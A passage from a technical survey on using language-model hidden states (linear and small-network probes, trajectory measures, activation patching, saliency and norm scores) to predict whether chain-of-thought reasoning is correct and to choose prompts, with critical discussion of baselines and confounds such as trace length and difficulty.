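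To train a probe, researchers run the model on questions with known answers and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. They label each trace by whether its final answer is correct, as for an outcome reward model, and fit w and b with the same loss. The language model doesn't change. Researchers often train a separate probe on each layer, and the middle or upper-middle layers usually work best.

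With 4,096 weights and 1,000 traces, a linear probe can usually fit random labels perfectly, so its accuracy on the training traces is uninformative. Researchers therefore penalise large weights or compress the hidden states before fitting the probe, and they test it on new questions.

Many probes are small neural networks, which can detect more complicated patterns than linear probes but can also do some of the computation themselves. If a linear probe succeeds, the hidden state already contained the information in a simple form.

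### What an AUROC of 0.8 means

If a probe has an AUROC of 0.8, a randomly chosen right trace scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 80% of the time. The probe's accuracy in classifying individual traces can be lower. If the scores of right and wrong traces form two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.8 puts their centres about 1.2 standard deviations apart, and a cutoff halfway between them classifies 72% of each kind correctly.

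Suppose 900 of 1,000 traces are right. At that cutoff, the probe flags 72 of the 100 wrong traces and about 250 of the right ones, so more than three-quarters of its flags are false alarms. A probe like this can help choose among several answers, but it can't certify that any one of them is right.

### Predicting success before the reasoning

*Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a probe can predict, before a model writes anything, if its chain of thought will reach the right answer. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B a chain-of-thought prompt with each of thousands of mathematics problems, and saved the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The probe, a small neural network, made its prediction from that state. For each model and problem set, the researchers used 10,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. The model's answer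 was right in half of them, so guessing would score 50%.

They compared the probe with BERT, an older and much smaller language model that they trained to make the same prediction from the text alone. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Model and problems | BERT, before the trace | Probe, before the trace | Probe, after the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra questions | 53.5 | 60.0 | 69.4 |
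| Llama, olympiad problems | 69.1 | 76.4 | 75.9 |
| Llama, Chinese school exercises | 66.2 | 69.1 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, algebra questions | 60.1 | 64.7 | 80.2 |
| Mistral, olympiad problems | 68.8 | 71.8 | 75.9 |
| Mistral, Chinese school exercises | 65.5 | 67.1 | 71.4 |

Before the trace began, the probe beat BERT in all six cases. Some of the leads are small, though, and with 1,000 test examples a gap of two or three points could be due to chance. A stronger text classifier might also have narrowed the gap.

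A prediction made before the trace exists can only reflect the question, the prompt, and the model's general ability to handle them, so it can't judge the trace itself. For Llama on olympiad problems, having the whole trace didn't improve the prediction at all. But when the researchers stopped Llama 30% of the way through 100 olympiad traces and asked for its answer, it was right only 18% of the time, about the same as without any chain of thought. At 99% of the way through, it was right 33% of the time. So the early hidden states seem to show how likely the model is to succeed, but the model still needs the trace to reach many of its correct answers.

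In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) applied a linear probe to the first few tokens of reasoning traces for 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH. The main model was Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. After four tokens, the probe predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.84. The best baseline, which combined the length of the text so far with the model's uncertainty about the next token, reached only 0.59 after eight tokens.

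Most of that 0.84 could come from telling hard problems from easy ones. Qwen solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a scorer given only each problem's group would reach an AUROC of about 0.77. Within each group, the probe's AUROC after four tokens was 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. These figures are more informative, although difficulty also varies within a group.

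Another weakness is that David stopped every trace at 512 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. About 38% of the traces were unfinished at that limit. If most of those counted as wrong, they would be most of the wrong answers, and the probe may largely have predicted which problems would need more than 512 tokens.

### ReProbe: grading steps with a small probe

The probes described so far predict whether a whole trace will succeed. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva et al., 2025) trains a probe to judge each step, as a process reward model (PRM) does. The probe takes the hidden states from all layers at every token of a step, passes them through a small transformer, averages the results over the step, and outputs the probability that the step is correct. Another version uses attention weights and the scores of the most likely next tokens. Both versions have fewer than 10 million parameters, while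 the largest PRMs in the comparison have about 8 billion and are up to 810 times larger.

The main training set contained about 32,000 traces on problems from PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset. A language model that could see the right answer labelled the steps. One version used DeepSeek-R1 for this, and the other used the model that had written the traces. That model's labels worked about as well as DeepSeek-R1's.

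The researchers measured how well each scorer found wrong steps, using the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, recall is the share of wrong steps the scorer flags, and PR-AUC averages precision over all levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, PR-AUC has no fixed value for random guessing. On the Qwen3-8B traces, random scores had an average PR-AUC of 0.28.

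The next table compares ReProbe, trained only on mathematics, with the PRM that had the best overall average for each model. Reasoning mode was off for Qwen3-8B and on for the other two models.

| Model that wrote the traces | Scorer | Mathematics | Planning and general questions | Average of eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | ReProbe | 0.403 | 0.474 | 0.447 |
| | Best PRM | 0.371 | 0.460 | 0.427 |
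| Qwen3-8B | ReProbe | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |
| | Best PRM | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3-32B | ReProbe | 0.631 | 0.558 | 0.585 |
| | Best PRM | 0.748 | 0.532 | 0.613 |

These are strong results for a probe of this size. It trails the PRM overall on Qwen3-32B because of GSM8K, where the probe scored 0.535 and the PRM scored 0.930. The probe was slightly ahead on the other seven sets combined.

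It is less clear that the hidden states explain ReProbe's advantage. ReProbe was trained on traces from the same model it later scored, while the PRMs were trained mostly on traces from other models. Training a small text classifier on the same 32,000 traces would help separate the effect of the hidden states from that of the training data. Better evidence for the hidden states is that adding ReProbe's score to a PRM's raised the PR-AUC on MATH from 0.586 to 0.613, so the probe had picked up something the PRM missed.

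The probe's architecture also mattered. The project page for *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Probing Internal States of Large Language Models* (2026) lists an overall score of 0.509 for a linear probe and 0.582 or 0.604 for the small transformer, depending on who labelled the steps. A simple weighted sum therefore misses much of what ReProbe finds.

ReProbe helped less in choosing answers. When it picked among ten solutions per problem from Qwen3-8B (five for planning problems), average accuracy rose from 59.8% to about 62%. The best PRM reached 61.5%, and a perfect choice would have reached 72.1%. With Qwen3-1.7B in its reasoning mode, ReProbe reached 60.6% and the best PRM reached 63.0%. Choosing by the model's own token probabilities, which needs no training, also reached 60.6%.

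### Measures of the path through a trace

A probe has to be trained for each model, and it usually covers only one moment or step. In *Tracing the Traces*, Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) instead used fixed formulas to measure how the hidden states change over a whole trace. They contrast this with concurrent work by Anqi Zhang and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), which trained probes to detect when an intermediate answer is likely to be right, so that the model can stop there.

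Vilas and colleagues cut each trace into blocks of 500 tokens and average the hidden states in each block. Call the averages at one layer s₁ to s_N. They then compute three numbers and average each over the layers:

- *Net change* is the distance from start to finish divided by the number of blocks, ‖s_N − s₁‖ / N.
- *Cumulative change* is the total distance travelled, the sum of ‖s_n − s_{n−1}‖.
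- *Aligned change* is the average cosine between each move, s_n − s_{n−1}, and the overall move, s_N − s₁. It is 1 if every move points straight at the end point.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers and a trace had three blocks. The table compares a fairly direct path with one that starts in the wrong direction.

| Path | Net change | Cumulative change | Aligned change |
|---|---|---|---|
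| (0, 0) → (3, 0) → (3, 4) | 1.67 | 7.0 | 0.70 |
| (0, 0) → (−3, 0) → (3, 4) | 1.67 | 10.2 | 0.17 |

The researchers tested these measures on three reasoning models of about 14 billion parameters, using science questions, AIME problems and route-planning puzzles. Correct traces tended to have more net change, less cumulative change and better alignment. The average AUROCs were 0.71 for net change, 0.74 for cumulative change (with its sign reversed) and 0.73 for aligned change. Measures of the model's confidence in its final answer did much worse, at 0.44 to 0.59.

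Trace length could plausibly explain these results instead, because all three measures depend on it. Suppose each move of the hidden state had size 1 and a random direction. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so after M moves the aligned change would be about 1/√M, which is 0.5 for four moves and 0.25 for 16. Net change would fall from about 0.40 to 0.24, and cumulative change would rise from 4 to 16. The shorter trace would score better on all three measures, even though neither trace contains any reasoning. Harder questions tend to produce both longer traces and more wrong answers, so the effect of length alone could raise the AUROCs well above 0.5. Vilas and colleagues did not include length as a baseline in that comparison.

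A second test did include choosing the shortest answer as a baseline. A model generated up to five answers to a question, and the researchers accepted the first one whose score passed a threshold they had set on other questions. If none passed, they took a majority vote. Compared with always voting over five answers, this used 48% fewer tokens on average and raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while choosing the shortest of the five lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. So the measures do more than favour short answers, at least when the candidates all answer the same question. The biggest gain, from 70% to 84% for one model, was on AIME's 30 problems, where choosing the shortest answer also reached 80%.

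A year later, Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argued that averaging over 500 tokens and over all layers hides useful detail. Their measure, called StALT, works token by token. For token t and layer l, let a(t, l) be how far the hidden state at that layer moved since the previous token, and c(t, l) how far it moved since the previous layer. Then

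StALT = average over t of Σ_l W(t, l) × a(t, l),

where W(t, l) is e^c(t, l) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all layers. The layers that change the hidden state most at a given token therefore count most. If c is larger by 3 at one layer than at another, that layer gets about 20 times the weight.

Correct traces tended to have higher StALT scores. This does not contradict the finding on cumulative change, because StALT is an average per token rather than a total over the trace. The gap between correct and incorrect traces was largest for reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH-500. It was smaller on graduate-level science questions and on subjects such as law and history, where answers depend more on recall, and it was weak or inconsistent in two models without reasoning training.

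Furuya and Tanimura included a length baseline, and token count alone was competitive with StALT at predicting correct answers. To check whether StALT was only measuring length, they grouped Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 traces by length and found that StALT still predicted correctness within the groups. This is useful evidence, but it covers only one model and one set of problems.

### Where probes fall short

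Subhnil and colleagues ran the most demanding test of these ideas on the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models in reasoning mode. They collected 144,000 traces from each model on about 36,000 hard mathematics problems. Before evaluating any probes, they decided to count a probe as using information in the hidden states only if its AUROC beat that of the best baseline without hidden states by at least 0.05.

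The main probe, a small transformer trained on final answers, reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. The baseline was a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, where the final answer appeared, and how long the sentences were. It reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's lead of about 0.035 was too large to be chance, but it fell short of the margin.

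This result depended on the choice of baseline. A simpler classifier, logistic regression on the same eleven features, reached only 0.75 and 0.74. The probe would have passed against that baseline for both models, and the paper could have reported that hidden states contain substantial information missing from the text.

#### Three kinds of failure

The researchers also asked what kinds of wrong trace the probe catches. They cut each wrong trace at many points and sampled 8 or 16 continuations from each point to estimate its continuation value, the chance of still reaching the right answer. They called the trace recoverable at a point if the value there or at any later point was above 0.1. For example, if the values along a trace are 0.50, 0.25, 0.38, 0 and 0, the trace is recoverable up to the third point, and the step that ends at the fourth point ruined it.

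This gives three types of failure. In a *capability gap*, the trace is unrecoverable from the start. A *ruined trace* (the paper's term is PIT) becomes unrecoverable partway through, and a *near miss* stays recoverable to the end but still gives a wrong answer. The table shows how often the probe missed each type, where a miss means giving a wrong trace at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Failure type | Share of the 8B model's wrong traces | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
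|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Ruined trace | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The high miss rates are partly due to the cutoff. Only about 17% of the 8B model's traces were wrong, so a well-calibrated probe should give most traces more than a 50% chance of being correct. A stricter cutoff would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms.

The probe's ranking of the failures is more troubling, because it does not depend on the cutoff. For the 8B model, a random ruined trace scored higher than a random near miss 76% of the time. After the researchers controlled for length, difficulty, answer position and the initial chance of success, the probe still missed ruined traces 12.5 percentage points more often than near misses. For the 4B model, the difference was only 3.7 points. The probe may be responding to signs of doubt, which a near miss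 still contains, whereas in a ruined trace the model has settled firmly on a wrong answer.

This could distort a comparison of prompts. Suppose prompts A and B each give 80 right answers out of 100, but A's errors are near misses and B's are ruined traces. The probe will tend to favour B, although a second attempt would fix more of A's errors.

A different probe on the same hidden states reversed the order. Trained on the continuation values of wrong traces, it scored a ruined trace above a near miss only 40% of the time. The two probes also differed in other parts of their training, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal. The ranking depended on the probe's training as well as on what the hidden states contained.

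#### Finding the step that went wrong

A probe that scores soundness should ideally show where a trace fails. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to find the step that ruined a trace, and compared it with a rule that uses only the trace's length. These steps tend to come late, typically about 70% to 75% of the way through, so the rule always guesses the same fraction of the trace's length.

On 2,289 ruined traces from the 4B model, the probe came within two steps of the correct step 46.3% of the time, and the length rule did so 46.9% of the time. The researchers trained the probe ten times, and it never beat the rule. For the 8B model, they tested only a probe that estimated continuation values, which scored 42.9% against 50.3% for the rule.

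The hidden states may still contain some information about the failing step. The probe and the length rule disagreed on about a third of the traces, and in those cases each was right about as often as the other. Averaging five probes beat the length rule by 2.6 points in one set-up and by 1.7 points in another, though the smaller lead could have been chance.

The test itself also has problems. In about half of the traces, a data-processing mistake saved the hidden state from an earlier step as that of the last step. Each label rests on a few sampled continuations, so the labels are noisy, which the researchers think is a bigger problem than the processing mistake. Those continuations also stopped at 4,096 tokens, while the original traces could run to about 16,000. A problem that needs a longer solution may therefore count as a capability gap even if the model can solve it.

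The step that ruins a solution may not be the first false one, because a model can recover from a false step or reach a dead end after a valid one. ReProbe's success at finding wrong steps is compatible with these results because Ni and colleagues used labels for correctness, while Subhnil and colleagues used labels for recoverability.

### Separating soundness from length, format and difficulty

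Training encourages a probe to use anything in the hidden states that correlates with right answers, including length, format and difficulty, even though none of these shows that the reasoning is sound. In the experiments by Afzal and colleagues, Mistral often ended a wrong solution to a multiple-choice question by suggesting that the options contained a mistake. BERT may have learned to use such remarks, and by the end of the trace it could predict success 71.8% of the time. A probe could learn to detect the same remarks from the hidden states and appear to have detected bad reasoning.

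If wrong traces in the training data are mostly long, a probe may learn to give short traces high scores. If someone then changed the prompt to ask for brief working, the new traces would score well even if the change made the model skip necessary steps.

Several checks can expose this. The most basic is to compare the probe with a strong baseline that doesn't use hidden states, and the logistic regression shows how much the comparison depends on the baseline's strength. Researchers can also remove the effect of known variables. When Subhnil and colleagues did this for trace length, difficulty, the source of the problem and two features of the answer, the AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.73 for the 4B model and 0.72 for the 8B model. About a quarter of the probe's advantage over guessing disappeared. The rest could come from soundness or from a cue that nobody measured.

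Test questions must also be new to the probe. If other traces on the same problem are in the training data, the probe can learn which problems are hard. Subhnil and colleagues tested this with a split in which 97.6% of the test traces shared a problem with a training trace. The AUROC barely changed, but for the 4B model the difference in miss rates between ruined traces and near misses rose from 3.7 to 8.5 points. That would have passed the 8-point threshold they had set in advance for a real effect.

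Comparing traces that answer the same question is a stricter check because it holds the question's difficulty constant. Choosing among several answers to one question makes this comparison automatically, which is one reason gains there are more convincing than a high AUROC over a mixture of questions.

It is also useful to test probes on new kinds of task, since a cue from the format of mathematics problems is unlikely to help with planning a trip. ReProbe scores higher than the PRMs on these tasks in most cases. On questions from StrategyQA, however, it scored only 0.302 with Qwen3-32B, while a PRM with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.527. ReProbe also did better with more varied training questions, scoring 0.507 overall with 2,000 varied mathematics problems and 0.461 with 2,000 similar ones.

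None of these checks shows that the model uses the information a probe finds. According to Subhnil and colleagues, *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan et al., 2026) also found a signal of correctness in hidden states. But pushing two models' hidden states toward "correct" did not consistently make their answers more accurate.

### Access to the model's internals

Every method here requires the model's hidden states, so only people who can run the model themselves or whose provider exposes those states can use it. Providers of proprietary models typically don't expose them. One could feed a commercial model's trace to an open model and probe that instead, but this would show how the open model processes the text, not how the commercial model produced it.

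Even with an open model, a trained probe works only for the model whose hidden states it learned from, so ReProbe needs new labels and training for each model. A PRM can score text from any model. Ni and colleagues estimate that training one probe takes about four hours on a single high-end processor. Once trained, ReProbe ran between 2.6 and 25 times faster than leading PRMs, so the extra work is worthwhile mainly for someone who scores many traces from the same model.

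## Measuring what a prompt changes inside the model

Probes score a trace regardless of which prompt produced it. Some researchers have instead looked for the prompt's effect inside the model, such as how much information passes from the prompt's words into the reasoning. If these effects predict success, they could help someone choose between prompts without an answer key, and might also explain why one prompt works better than another.

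### Choosing a prompt for each question

The best prompt for a task overall isn't the best for every question in it. *Instance-adaptive Zero-shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GSM8K that a model solves after "Don't think. Just feel." but gets wrong after "Let's think step by step." Its method therefore uses a saliency score to choose a prompt for each question.

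When a transformer processes a token, each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far. A large weight doesn't prove that the information affected the answer, so the saliency score multiplies the weight by a gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes:

I(i, j) = | A(i, j) × ∂L/∂A(i, j) |

Here A(i, j) is the weight that token j gives to an earlier token i, and L is the loss. A weight of 0.4 scores 0.02 with a gradient of 0.05, but 0 with a gradient of 0. The product roughly estimates how much removing that connection would change the loss. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so the score doesn't show whether a connection helps or does harm.

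The method has four steps:

1. Add one of nine candidate sentences to the question, and let the model write until a program recognises a phrase such as "the answer is" followed by an answer.
2. Compute the saliency of each pair of tokens at that point.
3. Average the scores over all pairs that run from question to prompt, from question to rationale (the paper's word for the trace), and from prompt to rationale.
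4. Take a weighted sum of the three averages, with weights that add up to 1, and average it over selected layers and heads.

Yuan and colleagues use the resulting score in two ways. A sequential version tries the prompts in a fixed order and stops at the first one that passes a threshold. A voting version runs all nine, keeps the three with the highest scores, and returns their most common answer.

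The paper describes the loss only as cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving a target token low probability, and doesn't specify whether the target is the right answer or the model's own. If it is the right answer, the method needs the answers to the questions it is supposed to solve, and its accuracy gains mean little. If it is the model's own answer, the score can be computed without the right answers, though the researchers still used training data to set the thresholds. With either target, the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain of the target token, so the score partly reflects confidence.

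### How well saliency picks prompts

Yuan and colleagues compared 50 right and 50 wrong answers by Qwen-14B on GSM8K. All three flows were stronger on average when the answer was right. The flow from question to prompt peaked in the early layers, and the flow from prompt to rationale rose slightly in later ones. They interpret this to mean that good reasoning first gathers the question's content into the prompt's tokens, then draws on both the question and the prompt.

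Length could explain part of the difference. Because each token's attention weights add up to 1, the average weight is 0.01 over 100 tokens but 0.0025 over 400. Longer traces therefore tend to have weaker average flows, and they also tend to come from harder questions. The researchers chose the 100 examples at random and did not match them by length.

On six tasks with Llama-3-8B and Qwen-14B, the voting version beat the best single prompt in all twelve comparisons, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. With Llama-3-70B, the gains were 0.6 to 1.8 points. The best single prompt is a demanding baseline, because finding it requires testing all nine. But voting may account for much of the gain. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3-8B on the three tasks for which the paper also reports the highest-scoring prompt by itself.

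| Task | Best single prompt for the task | Vote of the top three per question | Top prompt per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56.7% | 59.7% | 53.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 40.0% | 42.4% | 36.8% |
| Causal judgement | 16.0% | 19.3% | 15.5% |

The last column tests the score most directly, and there the score did worse than using one good prompt throughout. The score seems to filter out bad prompts. On GSM8K, a vote of all nine prompts reached 52.5%, while a vote of the top three by score reached 66.3%. But a short trial on training questions would also have eliminated prompts such as "By the fact that the earth is round," which reached only 12.1% alone. It would be fairer to compare the score's top three with a vote of the three prompts that did best in such a trial.

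Some of the gains are also small. The table's gains on causal judgement and object tracking are six questions each, out of 187 and 250. Causal judgement questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing should score about 50%. An accuracy of 16% suggests that the program often failed to find an answer in the output, and a better prompt may only have produced a more recognisable format.

The sequential version is sensitive to its threshold. On GSM8K, it reached 65.4% accuracy at the chosen value, but 64.7% and 62.8% at the nearest values tested on either side. The best single prompt reached 64.5%. The sequential version was also slower, taking 4,751 seconds on SVAMP, a set of simpler arithmetic problems, compared with 2,657 seconds for the best single prompt. The voting version takes even longer because it needs nine runs and nine gradient calculations for every question.

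### The same measure on learned prompts

Fan, Xie and colleagues applied saliency to soft prompts in *Improving Complex Reasoning with Dynamic Prompt Corruption* (March 2025). A soft prompt is a list of vectors, 100 in this paper, that researchers train on a task and place before the question. The vectors need not correspond to words.

Fan and colleagues measured the flow from the soft prompt to the second half of the reasoning, in the model's last layer. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the flow was stronger when the answer was wrong. Yuan and colleagues had found more flow from prompt to rationale when the answer was right. Both results could hold, since Yuan and colleagues studied prompts written in ordinary sentences and averaged over the whole rationale. But a general prompt score would need a rule for when stronger flow should raise the score and when it should lower it.

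The 2025 method uses the measure to decide when to change the soft prompt. If too many tokens in the second half of a trace draw heavily on the soft prompt, the method masks the vector with the strongest flow, removes the smallest 10% of the values in the others, and runs the model again. With Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 65.5% to 67.6%. Masking on every question gave 65.8%, and masking at random positions gave 51.3%. Across three models and three math datasets, the gains over the unmodified soft prompt ranged from 1.4 to 8.7 points.

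These controls are better evidence for saliency than the prompt-selection results, because they test whether it correctly identifies where and when to intervene. But six researchers worked on both papers, so the later one is not an independent replication. It is also about repairing one prompt after a first attempt at the question, rather than choosing between prompts.

### Hidden-state norms and sensitivity to wording

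A different approach favours prompts that should make the answer less sensitive to small changes in the input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, model reasoning as a repeated function, h_k = f(h_{k−1}, x), where x represents the input and h_k is the hidden state after k steps. They assume that small changes have limited effects:

‖f(h₁, x₁) − f(h₂, x₂)‖ ≤ γ‖h₁ − h₂‖ + C‖x₁ − x₂‖, with γ < 1.

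If a change of wording moves the input by δ, the hidden state after K steps then moves by at most

(Aγᴷ + C(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ)) × ‖δ‖,

where A is the largest effect after one step, relative to the size of δ. As K grows, this approaches C‖δ‖/(1 − γ) rather than zero, so even endless reasoning comes with no guarantee that the effect of the wording disappears.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that more steps reduce the effect. Their experiments did find less variation in answers as the number of steps increased, but their bound doesn't support the conclusion. In their model, reasoning starts from the same zero state under either wording, so A can't be larger than C, and the bound rises with the number of steps, K. With γ = 0.5 and A = C = 1, the bound is 1.5 after one step, 1.75 after two, and close to 2 after many.

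For a simplified transformer, they show that their limits on γ and C grow with the norms, or lengths, of the input vector and the hidden state. Larger norms should therefore go with greater sensitivity. To test this, they ran four models on three sets of questions with 11 to 29 prompts each and measured how much the answers to each question varied, from 0 (all the same) to 1 (all different). For example, four prompts that gave the answers 9, 9, 9 and 27 would score 0.41. This variation correlated at 0.51 with the input norm and 0.23 with the hidden-state norm. Both figures pool all the models and question sets, so they may partly reflect differences between models.

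The theory yields a way to score prompts without knowing the right answers. For each question, Wang and colleagues choose the prompt with the smallest product of the two norms. They tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using candidates from three automatic prompt optimisers. On the graduate-level science set GPQA, Llama scored 32.3% with the chosen prompts, while the candidates averaged 26.6% and the best optimiser reached 27.6%. Across the six combinations of model and question set, the chosen prompts beat the candidates' average by 0.4 to 8.0 points. They beat the best optimiser in four combinations and tied with it in two.

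This is the clearest sign so far that an internal measure can help choose prompts without an answer key. But the method has to run every candidate prompt on every question to get the hidden states, so it also has every candidate's answer. A majority vote over those answers would take about the same compute, and the researchers compared their method only with single prompts.

### Activation patching

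The norms and the saliency patterns are correlations, so they can't show that a hidden state causes a right answer. Activation patching tests this by copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used it to compare step-by-step and direct answers to GSM8K questions:

1. They told the model to reason step by step, and saved the hidden state at every token it wrote, in about half the layers.
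2. They gave it the same question with an instruction to answer only with the final number.
3. At the last token of this direct prompt, they replaced the hidden state in one layer with a saved state from the same layer.
4. They let the model continue, and checked its answer.

Without patching, Llama-3.1-8B answered 84.6% of the questions correctly with steps and 8.7% directly. At least one patch led to the right answer on 99.5% of the questions for Llama and 99.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's own trace ended in a wrong answer on 211 questions, and only six of these had no successful patch. In one question, an oven reaches 468 degrees when set to 450, and the problem is to find the setting that would give 520. The trace added 4% to 520 and ended with 541. After a patch from the word "temperature" in that trace, the direct run divided 520 by 1.04 and gave the correct answer, 500.

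The 99.5% is weaker evidence than it seems, because one successful patch was enough for a question to count. Llama's traces averaged about 170 tokens, which allowed roughly 2,700 patches per question. When random vectors of the same length replaced patches that had worked, the model still produced the right answer 20.7% of the time. So the content of the state usually mattered, but some recoveries probably came from disturbing the model and trying again.

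The share of successful patches is more informative. It averaged 12.6% for traces that ended in a wrong answer, and it separated right traces from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82. Useful states also occur in wrong traces, but they are less common there than in right ones.

After a patch, the model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, compared with 10.8% when it gave only an answer. Hidden states from the first quarter of a trace worked more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0%), and states at verbs worked more often than states at numbers about to enter a calculation (41.8% against 13.2%). Many successful patches therefore seem to start the model reasoning again rather than supply a finished result. For a wrong trace, that resembles a second attempt at the problem, which might have succeeded anyway. The results are good evidence that one hidden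 state can switch a model from answering at once to working through a problem, but weaker evidence that the model had already found the right answer before writing a wrong one.

### Directions built with the right answers

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026), Mehrafarin and Konstas extended these experiments to 9,120 questions from 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and film recommendations. They labelled a state *recovering* if patching it into the direct run gave the right answer, and *failed* otherwise. On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

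Linear probes separated the two kinds of state on new questions, with a mean AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Early states recover more often than late ones, so a probe might learn only a state's position in the trace. To check, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and these reached only 0.55 and 0.53. This control doesn't rule out the influence of question difficulty on the probes' results. Probes transferred weakly between tasks, with a mean AUROC of 0.66 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen.

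Mehrafarin and Konstas then used the labels to change the model's answers. For each question, they averaged the recovering states to get c⁺ and the failed states to get c⁻, and computed the direction

d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻.

They turned the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along d, without changing its length, and let the model answer. For example, if hidden states had only two numbers, with c⁺ = (4, 4) and c⁻ = (2, 0), then d would be (3, 4), and a state of (10, 0) would become (6, 8). The table shows average accuracy over the 25 tasks.

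| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 52% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 69% | 77% |
| Direct prompt, turned towards the question's own d | 85% | 86% |
| Direct prompt, turned towards the failed average c⁻ | 9% | 16% |
| Direct prompt, turned towards the task's average d | 46% | 50% |

When each question had its own direction, the model wrote an average of 19 tokens, about a tenth as many as with the step-by-step prompt.

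The method behind the 85% can't be used in practice, because finding the recovering states requires knowing the right answer to each question. On yes-or-no questions, the directions might do little more than push the model towards the correct word. Qwen's results on causal judgement fit this explanation. The directions raised accuracy from 56% to 86%, while step-by-step prompting gave 55%, even though the probe could barely tell recovering from failed states on new questions (AUROC 0.52). The explanation is less convincing for GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. The directions raised Llama's accuracy on it from 9% to 86%, and the model typically wrote out a short calculation before answering.

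The average direction for each task is a better guide to what someone could use on new questions. These averages gave no overall gain, even on the questions that supplied the directions, but they did help on the two tasks that require the most calculation. The average direction raised Llama's accuracy from 9% to 32% on GSM8K, and from almost 0% to 48% on a set of arithmetic expressions. On these two tasks, it may work as a general push to write out steps, which a one-sentence prompt can also provide.

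### What a prompt score would need

Each of these methods suggests a way to score a prompt, but none is a complete score for a whole task.

| Possible score | Where it needs right answers | Work for each prompt and question | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Setting thresholds, and possibly the loss | One trace and one gradient calculation | Its top choice did worse than the best single prompt |
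| Product of norms | Nowhere | One trace | No comparison with a majority vote |
| Share of recovering states | Every question | One trace and hundreds or thousands of patched runs | Tested with only one step-by-step instruction per task |
| Probe for recovering states | Training the probe | One trace | Same as above |
| Angle to the direction d | Every question | One pass over the prompt | No way to find d for a new question |

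Saliency and norms are the closest to practical use, but so far they have only been used to choose a prompt for one question at a time. Ranking prompts for a whole task would require averaging the score over many questions and checking that prompts with better averages also have higher accuracy. Nine prompts are too few for a sensitive test, since the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

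A prompt could be scored by the average share of recovering states in its traces, meaning states that give the right answer when patched. A probe could estimate this share much faster, but nobody knows whether a probe trained on one prompt's traces would be accurate on another's. The two parity templates from the step-template experiments would make a good test, because the running count is known to help and the list of yeses and noes is known to fail. If the score tracks useful computation, the running count should produce many more recovering states.

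The angle between a prompt's last hidden state and d would be the most attractive score, because it requires no trace. Some evidence suggests that the angle matters. When Mehrafarin and Konstas turned Llama's state a quarter of the way towards d, accuracy rose from 46% to 54%, and it reached 71% at halfway and 85% at three-quarters. A prompt that left the model closer to d might therefore do better, although changing a state directly isn't the same as changing the words that produce it. But d is hard to find without the answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a model to predict it from the direct prompt alone, and using the predicted directions barely changed accuracy.

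## Scoring the wording of a prompt and the statistics of its outputs

Most commercial providers don't give the access needed to measure a model's hidden states. Other researchers judge a prompt from its text, or from simple statistics of the answers it produces, such as how often repeated runs agree. These scores are usually easy to compute, and some need no answer key. Several began as ways to choose prompts for short classification tasks, so good results on those tasks may not carry over to chain-of-thought prompts.

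### How familiar the wording is

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens, w₁ to w_T, it is

exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}) ).

Text with familiar wording has low perplexity. If a model gives the tokens of a two-token text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time.

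In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) proposed that low-perplexity prompts work better because the model has probably seen similar phrases in training. They collected at least about 100 prompts for each task, mostly paraphrases, and averaged each prompt's perplexity over 1,000 task inputs. The calculation doesn't include the answers, so it needs no answer key.

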